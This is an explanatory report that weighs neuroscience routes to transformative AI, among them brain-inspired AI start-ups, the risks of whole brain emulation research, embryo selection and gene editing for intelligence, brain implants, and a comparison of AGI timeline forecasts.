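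Experience replay has a similar history. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, published in 2015, stored its past moves and trained on them in random order. Its designers compared this to how the hippocampus, a brain region, replays recent experience during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had already described the technique for artificial agents in 1992, two years before the best-known report of replay in sleeping rats.

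*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts 20 deep learning innovations by how much they owe to neuroscience. It finds a strong influence on only two, the neural network and the convolutional network, both from before 1990. Five more have a weak connection, and the other thirteen, including the transformer, have none.

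Counting innovations this way slightly understates neuroscience's contribution, because the neural network counts as one item in twenty and most of the others would be pointless without it. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) gives neuroscience more credit, tracing the brain's influence on machine learning from the perceptron, an artificial neural network of the 1950s, onwards. But a founding idea from the 1950s is little guide to whether the next $100 million of brain research will help AI.

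AI research may also have taken little from brain research so far because neuroscientists had little to offer. For most of this history they could record only a few cells at a time, and they still can't explain how a cortex learns a language. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues more optimistically that brains can teach AI researchers about learning from less data and using less energy. If so, brain research could quickly contribute more once somebody has the right measurements.

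### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

Investors are now funding work based on that hope. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) cites a Wired report that Flourish, which develops brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million in June at a $2.5 billion valuation. Bezos provided about a fifth of it. One founder, Thomas Reardon, led the development of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, retrained as a neuroscientist and later ran Meta's work on neural interfaces. The other, Rob Williams, is a former Amazon vice-president.

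Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* describes the long-term aim as finding the "core algorithm" that brains run and building AI on it. According to the Latvian news site bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), Reardon wants a synthetic brain that uses 50 watts or less and keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory, which most of today's models don't do. The Ukrainian agency РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* adds that Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that recur across the cortex. The same article gives a timeline of seven to ten years for a full artificial counterpart of the human brain. The company hopes to sell products sooner, starting with a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, and is talking to a chip maker about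 putting its algorithms into phones.

Flourish admits that it has no results to show yet, bb.lv reports, but it expects to present several models soon. РБК-Україна cites other recent research in which a fruit fly's neural network was ten times as efficient as a transformer, but doesn't specify the task or how efficiency was measured. If the task was one that suits a fly's brain, the result would be weak evidence of a similar saving in writing software.

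The company's energy comparison may overstate the brain's advantage. It points out that a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, or about 600 watts compared with 20. But a chip in a data centre may be answering many people at once, so the difference in energy per answer could be much smaller. The data comparison is better evidence that the brain does something current AI doesn't, although children also see, touch and handle things, and start with whatever evolution built into them.

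There is some reason to think the cortex has a general method of learning. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that it had rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals learned to use it for seeing. This suggests that one piece of cortex can learn very different jobs, but it doesn't show that the method is simple, or that it would work well without the rest of the brain. A search for the algorithm also has no obvious intermediate milestones.

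Still, Flourish changes the balance of effort. According to the memo, the whole field of emulation probably spends in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Flourish, which wants to use the brain's methods but not to copy any person's brain, has raised at least five times that amount.

### The argument that emulation research does net harm

People who oppose emulation research now point to Flourish as the sort of company that would exploit it. In the fullest version of their argument, from mid-2026, they concede that a finished human emulation would be extremely valuable, because an emulated person would begin with human values, could think faster and carefully improve their own mind, and might protect others from dangerous AI. They think the trouble comes from everything researchers would have to invent first.

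Brain research advances unevenly because some cells are harder to reach than others, electrical signals take milliseconds while new synapses take days to grow, and a fly is much easier to scan than a person. Researchers will almost certainly understand many parts of the brain before they understand all of it. For years they would therefore have partial emulations, or the tools to make them, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a reliable way of copying a small piece of cortex.

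AI developers would then adopt whatever was useful. For example, if somebody published a working mouse emulation, a company could enlarge the emulated cortex a thousandfold and train the result like any other network. It would not have to wait for a human emulation or care whether the result still resembled a mouse. Developers could do the same with later emulations of monkeys and then chimpanzees.

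Emulation researchers might make matters worse by filling gaps in their data with machine learning. For example, if they knew how a neuron reacts over a few seconds but not how it changes over a day, they could train an artificial substitute until the whole system worked. But it is much easier to find some learning rule that works than to find the one humans use. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then become increasingly alien, while remaining quite capable. It would have lost the human values that justified the project, and its makers would have shown AI companies how to combine emulated brain parts with trained ones.

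Opponents conclude that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would probably be harmful, and that only solving it completely would be good. They don't think leaving out learning would make the intermediate stages safe and useful. An emulation that stays accurate for a minute and can't form lasting memories would be about as useful as existing language models.

In *The digital sphinx*, a trained network made up for having the wrong animal's connectome, which gives some experimental support to the claim about machine learning. The claim that progress will be gradual is hard to dispute. The claim about AI developers is doubtful, because they have had descriptions of neurons and cortical circuits for decades and used very few of them, and their models improve rapidly anyway. People can read every number inside a language model and still understand little of how it works, so a perfect scan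 of a brain might be just as uninformative.

Opponents reasonably answer that developers can enlarge and train a copied circuit without understanding it, much as they already train networks they don't understand. They add that if governments paused the development of large models, brain research could become the main source of new AI methods, presented as medical or humanitarian work. Their argument is strongest if such a pause happens. In 2026, AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a method that works, so a partial brain emulation would have to be very good to make much difference.

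### Byrnes's exception for connectomics

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, mostly agrees that a project to emulate a whole human brain would do harm. But he has defended connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, since 2023 because he thinks it would help alignment much more than it would help anyone build AGI.

He divides the brain roughly in two. The cortex and some other regions learn, and he thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Researchers can therefore study that algorithm in a small sample, and they have already mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and published tens of thousands of papers. In his view, mapping the rest would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the machinery of innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. He describes this part as a tangle of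 a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, of which laboratories characterise only about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A full wiring map would show which groups are most important to study.

Byrnes hopes researchers can learn how the brain makes people care about others, and then give an AI a similar motive. Publishing the answer would do little to speed up AI developers, because they can build a powerful system without it and mostly ignore the question of what goals the system should have.

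His argument fits what a connectome contains, since a map of the brain at one moment is poor evidence about the learning algorithm that most worries people. So the riskier part of emulation research is probably the experiments on how synapses change, which Byrnes's project doesn't need. Mapping still isn't fully separate from the riskier work, because cheaper scanning would also help Flourish, and a published map would give anyone who later worked out the learning rules a head start on a partial emulation.

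Some opponents object that you can't learn what a very intelligent mind would end up wanting by studying its drives apart from its intelligence, since such a mind might reconsider or rewrite them. They also distrust the argument that safety research can justify a little progress in capabilities. AI safety researchers have often accepted such progress, and the opponents think both the researchers and their funders judged those decisions badly. Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, and that refusing even the smallest risk would rule out nearly all work on alignment.

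The underlying disagreement is about time. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away and a long pause is achievable will object to anything that brings AGI closer. Byrnes thinks that stopping all the relevant research is hopeless, so slow projects should start now. He estimates that a basic human connectome might be ready around 2040, or 2050 with less money, which is late if today's models lead to AGI. His plan also suits AGI that learns from rewards roughly as animals do, and may be less relevant to systems that get much of their behaviour from human text.

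### A single sealed project

One proposal to avoid the leaks is to put all the work into a single secret project, which would publish nothing until it had a working human emulation. The project would still produce partial emulations, but it would keep them secret.

The project would be too large to hide easily. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year by expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes and, counting the people who make them, 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak. The world now produces a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Competitors would notice the order, and some of the staff would eventually leave. The Manhattan Project had wartime secrecy and military guards, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Even without a spy, news that a mouse emulation worked would show other people that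 emulation was worth trying.

In a stricter version, the project's staff would copy the brain in enough detail to run it without trying to understand how it works, to avoid extracting principles that AI companies could use. This is coherent in theory, but every proposal for making emulation practical relies on understanding which details to leave out. Byrnes points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate the individual transistors. The project would also need to test its methods on small animals, and those tests are partial emulations.

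A secret project would reduce the leaks, and a funder determined to pursue emulation would be sensible to keep the work on learning rules private. But it is much less plausible that the secrecy would last through a decade or more of research.

### What $100 million would do to AI timelines

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts a number on the danger. It estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies two quantities:

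acceleration in years = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The central values are 3% and 7%, which multiply to 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. Lower and higher values give a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 0.8 days is the total acceleration, however long advanced AI takes to arrive. More years mean more AI progress for neuroscience to speed up, but they also mean more neuroscience spending, of which the grant is a smaller share, and the memo explains that these two effects cancel. A table in the memo labels the figure as the acceleration per year until advanced AI arrives, but that seems to be a mistake.

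The 3% is a judgment based on the list of past innovations and on how small neuroscience budgets are compared with AI budgets. The memo also covers a rarer but larger effect. If there were a 20% chance each decade of a discovery about brains that moved AI forward by five years, neuroscience would contribute on average one year of progress per decade, or 10%. With the central estimate of 7%, that raises the effect of the grant to about two and a half days.

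These figures are useful mainly for showing that an ordinary grant is unlikely to matter much. They treat a dollar spent on emulation as an average dollar of neuroscience, most of which goes to people who aren't trying to build AI, so they may understate the effect of targeted research. Applied to Flourish, the central estimate would imply that $500 million aimed directly at the brain's learning algorithm advances AI by about four days.

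An average can also obscure a small chance of the large acceleration that opponents fear. If $100 million had one chance in a thousand of bringing AGI forward by five years, the average acceleration would be 1.8 days, well within the memo's range. Somebody could accept the memo's estimate and still reject that risk. Opponents are also concerned with research that gets close to succeeding, which most $100 million grants won't. Their objection is therefore weak against a modest grant for better brain staining, but considerably stronger against a programme large enough to have a serious chance of emulating a monkey.

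### Brain data as a source of safer AI

A more hopeful group of neuroscientists wants AI researchers to borrow deliberately from the brain to make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, starts from the fact that humans are the only known general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The roadmap proposes several ways to give AI systems some of these abilities, such as imitating the brain's sensory systems, training AI on brain recordings, working out what the brain rewards, and using neuroscience methods to study artificial neural networks.

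The best evidence concerns vision. An image classifier can mistake a picture of a panda for a gibbon after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at photographs. They then trained a classifier in the usual way, but added a penalty when the similarities it computed between pictures differed from those in the mouse neurons' responses. This classifier handled noisy images much better than an ordinary one and was harder to fool.

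A year later Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the first stage of a monkey's visual cortex in front of standard networks. On a mixture of deliberate attacks and ordinary blur and noise, the modified networks did 18% better than the originals, but only 3% better than the best existing defences. Most of the benefit was therefore available without modelling the monkey's brain. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on far more images matched or outperformed people on most of their tests with distorted pictures. Scale hasn't eliminated the weakness to deliberate attacks, so brain research may still help with that problem.

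Later work with language has helped capability more obviously than safety. In a study published in 2025, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva adjusted speech models to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning. This is an encouraging sign that brain recordings contain useful information, but also a small example of what opponents of emulation research worry about.

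None of these experiments concerns an AI system's goals. A network that recognises pandas reliably could still serve a system with the wrong goals, and nobody has yet used brain data to give an AI anything like compassion. Brain data is also scarce. The Natural Scenes Dataset, one of the richest collections of human brain scans, took 30 to 40 hours of scanning for each of eight people and covers about 73,000 pictures. Companies train image models on more than a billion pictures, so each scanned picture would have to contribute as much to training as over 10,000 ordinary ones for the dataset to have the same effect.

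## Raising human intelligence with genetics and brain implants

Some people would rather improve human brains than copy them into software. This route needs no breakthrough in AI, and companies already sell one version of it, choosing among IVF embryos by their DNA. Its effect on transformative AI depends on how much smarter the enhanced people would be and how soon they could start work.

### Embryo selection and its arithmetic

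In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors collect several eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for about five days. An embryologist can then take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Software adds up the tiny effects of many thousands of genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. The doctor implants the embryo with the highest score, without changing its DNA, and tries the next highest if that one fails.

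Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average benefit is:

expected gain = (expected top score among n embryos, in standard deviations) × (spread of predicted IQ among siblings)

The first factor depends only on the number of embryos. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo helps less than the one before. The second factor is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos with the same parents.

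Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) likens that to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But the spread is that wide only if the predictor captures every relevant genetic difference and those differences explain half of the variation in IQ. For a weaker predictor:

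spread = 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and R² is the share of the variation that the predictor explains. The 2 is there because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among strangers. A predictor that explains 5% of the variation gives a spread of about 2.4 points, and the gain from ten embryos falls to about 3.7.

Published estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection differ mainly because they assume different genetic predictors. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen calculated that using the best genetic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. He put the ceiling at about 9, because common genetic variants explained only about a third of the differences in existing test results. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of genetic enhancement,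 estimates a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos and 10.5 from a hundred.

### What companies claimed in 2025 and 2026

Nucleus Genomics, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, made the most prominent claim in September 2026, when it announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that this figure is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The company itself says that choosing the best embryo instead of an average one gains about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* had estimated gains of 3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

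The gap between the best and worst embryos is a poor guide for parents because they would not deliberately choose the worst one. Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021) argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the best embryo should be compared with one picked at random, because the gap between extremes can look large even when the predictor is weak.

The 7-point figure follows from the accuracy that Nucleus reports. The company says its score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. That gives a spread of about 4.6 points, and 1.54 × 4.6 is about 7.1. Herasight, a competitor, also screens embryos for IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*) and has reported a similar accuracy of about 20%.

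| Predictor | Spread among siblings | Gain from 5 embryos | From 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains 5% of variation | 2.4 points | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Nucleus's claim, 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| All common variants, 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Both companies' accuracy figures include a correction for a noisy test. They used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Someone who takes it twice may get quite different results. The test's published reliability is about 0.6, and if Nucleus used that number, its genetic score explains only about 11 or 12% of the variation in actual test results. The correction is standard and makes sense here because parents care about ability, not luck on a test. Without it, the gain from ten embryos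 would be about 5.5 points.

Many geneticists are unimpressed by genetic prediction of IQ. In The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, Sasha Gusev called an earlier Nucleus product inaccurate and confounded. Confounding arises because people with similar DNA also tend to live in similar places and circumstances. A polygenic score can therefore pick up social advantages as well as biology, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains. Those advantages don't differ between a couple's embryos. Patrick Turley told USC Dornsife that weak predictors "will perform even worse when used to select embryos".

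Tests on siblings address much of the concern about confounding, because siblings mostly grow up in the same home. But each company tested its own score, and Herasight has kept its algorithm secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry. In Herasight's American data, the effect was about a third weaker for African Americans and perhaps two-fifths weaker for East Asian Americans. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most evidence on this kind of screening comes from models rather than from children born after screening.

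A week before Nucleus announced its model, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, but its own accuracy figure supports the watchdog. With a score that explains 19% of the variation, the top-scoring embryo of ten would turn out to be the smartest only about a quarter of the time. Nearly as often, it would end up below the average for that couple's children, even though the average gain from choosing it is 7 points.

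The gain is also smaller in practice because the highest-scoring embryo often fails to implant. If each of five embryos had a 50% chance of becoming a baby, and the doctor tried them in order of score, the expected gain on Nucleus's figures would fall from 5.4 points to about 3. When Branwen modelled real patients with the 2016 score, he estimated a gain of less than one point.

A gain of a few IQ points would matter little for research unless very many parents took part. If 10,000 American couples of average intelligence had a child this way every year, and each child gained the full 7 points, about 57 of those children would have an IQ above 145, instead of about 14. Nearly 5,000 children in that range are already born in the United States each year, so the increase would be less than 1%.

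American law doesn't restrict this kind of selection. British clinics are not allowed to select embryos by polygenic score, although some couples have obtained their embryos' data and sent it to American companies. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the technology was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) suggests that governments consider prohibiting it, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that begin in adulthood. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

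### Lab-grown eggs and sperm

Better predictors can't add much. Nucleus says its predictor captures 62% of the variance that common variants explain. The gain from selection grows with the square root of the variance captured, so even a perfect score for those variants would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 7 points to only about 9. More embryos would help, but doctors can't safely collect many more eggs from one woman, so they would have to make eggs from other cells.

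In vitro gametogenesis could give a couple hundreds of embryos to choose from. Researchers turn skin or blood cells back into stem cells, which can become almost any tissue, and then guide the stem cells through the stages that normally produce eggs or sperm. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, choosing from a hundred embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, but would require testing every embryo.

The larger prize is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. The procedure has four steps:

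1. Score a batch of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Fertilise those eggs with that sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then implant.

Shulman and Bostrom imagined a round taking six months or less. Five rounds at 7 points each would add 35 IQ points within two and a half years, and about a quarter of the resulting children would have an IQ above 145. If 10,000 of these children were born each year, about 2,500 would be at that level, half as many as are now born in the United States each year.

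The real gain from five rounds would probably be smaller. Selection uses up genetic variation, and each round shuffles the DNA, which gradually separates the markers used in a score from the variants that affect intelligence. Nobody knows whether a score still predicts anything for a person far outside the range of the data used to build it. Stem cells grown for a long time also pick up mutations, including some linked to cancer. To avoid inbreeding, a programme would need many unrelated donors, so parents would be raising a child only distantly related to them. Branwen guessed that producing the first such embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million.

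Lab-grown eggs can produce live mice, though very inefficiently. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 630 embryos yielded seven pups. Human eggs are harder to grow because human cells develop more slowly and researchers understand their later stages poorly. By 2024 a group at Kyoto University had grown large numbers of early precursors of human eggs and sperm, but not mature eggs or sperm.

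A team at Oregon Health & Science University took a different approach in 2025. It moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard half their chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 eggs it produced grew into five- or six-day embryos after fertilisation, all with abnormal chromosomes. Even if the team fixes the abnormalities, each attempt uses up a donated egg, so the method could help an infertile couple but couldn't supply hundreds of embryos.

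Hayashi said in 2025 that usable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. *Iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, cites a similar forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2033 for the first birth. Iterated selection would come later, because the whole cycle must work reliably several times in a row. British law would have to change first, because it allows fertility treatment only with eggs and sperm from a person's own ovaries or testes. In the United States, a company would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin a trial.

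### Editing embryos

Gene editing could in principle put useful variants directly into an embryo, without the need to choose among dozens of sibling embryos. CRISPR, the best-known tool, uses a short guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. The gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

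Intelligence is a bad target for gene editing. A disease such as sickle cell anaemia comes from one faulty gene, but the largest common variants linked to IQ add only about 0.3 points per copy. Raising IQ by 15 points would therefore take about 50 successful edits. If each edit had a 95% chance of success, all 50 would succeed only about 8% of the time. Editors would also need to know which variants affect IQ, because changing a variant that is usually inherited with a causal one, but has no effect itself, would do nothing. A polygenic score doesn't require this knowledge, since either variant predicts IQ equally well.

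Even a single edit raises some safety problems. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place. It may also act after the embryo has begun to divide, leaving only some cells edited, so a test on a few cells can miss the problem. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University cut one gene in human embryos and found that many lost a large part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They avoid much of this damage but still make some unintended changes, which the child would pass on.

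A legal survey in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials of the practice. In 2025 three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Even so, Preventive, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, raised about $30 million that year. It wants to prevent inherited disease and says it will stay in the laboratory until the method is safe. If it succeeds, techniques for making several edits safely could later be used to raise intelligence, but this would also require a reliable list of genetic variants that causally affect it.

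### The wait for a generation to grow up

Methods that act on embryos can't produce researchers until the children grow up. A couple who choose an embryo now might have a child in 2027, who would turn 25 in 2052 and perhaps be finishing a doctorate. A prodigy might contribute a few years sooner. If lab-grown eggs produce a first baby in 2033 and iterated selection follows five years later, the first researchers born through iterated selection would start work in the early 2060s. More money could shorten the laboratory stage, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

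The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *New Paper* (2013) suggested that iterated selection might be the only enhancement, apart from emulation, powerful enough to affect how AI turns out this century. MIRI couldn't say whether the effect would be good or bad. Its interest in the subject made more sense when experts thought human-level AI was several decades away.

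Raising the intelligence of adults would avoid the delay, but no available method raises it much. A 2020 meta-analysis of stimulants in healthy people found average improvements on mental tests of about 0.2 standard deviations from methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.1 from modafinil. That would equal 2 or 3 IQ points if it carried over to general intelligence, which is doubtful. In a 2023 experiment, 40 volunteers tried to pack the most valuable combination of items into a knapsack with a weight limit, and they put in more effort but chose worse combinations on stimulants than on a placebo.

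Better nutrition has larger effects where people lack a basic nutrient. Correcting iodine deficiency can raise IQ by several points, but mainly when mothers get enough iodine during pregnancy, so most of the benefit comes only after their children grow up. More schooling also appears to raise IQ, though most researchers at AI laboratories have already had many years of it.

Some advocates have proposed editing the genes in an adult's neurons. Researchers would have to deliver the editing machinery to billions of cells, and the immune system may attack the viruses carrying it. Many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in adulthood might have no effect. No trial has tested whether such editing raises intelligence.

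### What brain implants have restored

Brain-computer interfaces also work in adults, and have much more funding. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain to record signals from neurons, and software learns which patterns accompany an intended movement or word. A paralysed person can then move a cursor by trying to move a hand. These devices have restored abilities lost to illness or injury, but none has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.

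Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant in Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man, in January 2024. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how he moves a cursor by thought. Some of the implant's threads later pulled out of his brain, and the company changed its methods. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which draws on the company's own publications, gives these figures:

- By late January 2026, 21 people had the implant, and signals had improved in 18 of the 20 who followed Arbaugh.
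- Several participants controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, the normal range for an able-bodied person with a mouse.
- Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each linked to a letter.
- The company reported no serious harm caused by the device, which no health authority has approved for sale.

Bits here measure the information in a choice. Someone who correctly picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second conveys 10 bits a second, since 2^10 is 1,024. Reaching that speed by thought is a great achievement for somebody who can't move their arms, but it only matches the speed other people already have.

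University groups have published some of the best results on speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that Casey Harrell, a man with motor neurone disease, could produce sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words at 97.5% accuracy and about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, stresses that people now use such systems at home. Neuralink, which has its own speech trial, said in September that it had turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words, but it had not yet published peer-reviewed data (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

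The nearest thing to enhancement is a 2018 experiment by a group from Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps form memories. They recorded the patterns that came before each patient's correct answers in a memory test, then played similar patterns back through the electrodes. Scores improved by about 35%. This is the best reason to think implants might eventually do more than transmit commands. But there were fewer than a dozen patients, many people with this kind of epilepsy already have poor memories, and remembering a picture for a minute is only a small part of intelligence.

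### Merge Labs and the limits of bandwidth

Merge Labs wants to connect healthy people as well as patients to computers. It describes its mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which announced that OpenAI was joining the company's first funding round. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that the round raised $252 million. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also co-founded Merge Labs.

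*OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain Computer Interfaces* says Merge proposes to reach neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and to exchange signals by methods such as ultrasound. Ultrasound travels deep into soft tissue, so a device might cover far more of the brain than a few threads in one patch of cortex. AI would interpret the weak, noisy signals. When the company launched, it had a research plan but no product.

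Reading brain activity with ultrasound will be difficult because bone scatters it, and the established method tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by a second or more. Engineered molecules might report activity more directly, but they would have to be delivered safely into an adult's brain and keep working there. If Merge solves these problems, its devices won't need electrodes pushed into brain tissue, a major obstacle to healthy people using such devices.

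A faster connection between brain and computer may not make anyone think better, and Bostrom doubted that it would. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons: implants carry health risks, the senses are already very good at getting information into the brain, and other parts of the brain would probably still limit people. The optic nerve alone carries roughly ten million bits a second. Someone who reads a difficult proof slowly does so because it takes time to understand, so delivering the page faster wouldn't help.

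Brain implants might speed up people's output of information, which is far slower than their input, but the gain may be small. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in a 2025 paper that people process information at only about 10 bits a second in tasks as varied as typing, playing video games and memorising cards. The rate is similar even when the hands have little to do, which suggests that much of the limit lies in the brain. If a researcher spends a tenth of the day typing, an implant that made typing instantaneous would speed up the day's work by only about 11%.

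Musk has argued that people need a much faster link to computers to keep up with AI. A two-way connection might do things that a keyboard can't, such as holding an intermediate result that the person would otherwise forget. To build one, engineers would have to write information into the cortex in a form it can use. Bostrom thought that sending thoughts directly between brains was infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. AI might learn one person's representations from enough recordings, much as software already learns the patterns for imagined finger movements. Concepts are much harder, because a patient can tell the software which finger they are trying to move, but nobody can yet say what pattern of activity would amount to understanding a theorem.

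## Which route is likely to arrive first

A child born from an embryo chosen today won't be ready to do research until the early 2050s, and no implant yet makes a healthy adult cleverer, so the main candidates to arrive first are AGI and whole brain emulation. Most people who have compared the two expect AGI first, though they disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

The forecast below with the earliest arrival date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post by the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The date from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, comes from its list of AGI questions in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers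 in 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the survey's results. Schons's forecast is the only one for emulation.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a set of tests, one of which needs a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
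| Grace and colleagues | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | An accurate emulation of a small animal comes first |

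### How far to trust the AGI dates

Lifland and colleagues also forecast that an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, will probably arrive in 2027. A company has one when it would rather do research with only its AI than with only the best human researchers in the world.

Their main reason is METR's report that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, which implies an AI speedup of roughly 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Several simple extrapolations now predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these methods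 is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company.

The group's forecasts also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A company with an automated coder would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, one report moved Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and another could move it back.

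In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows AI down. Naam gives the best evidence for later dates, which is that AI's performance on real research tasks at OpenAI has improved much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

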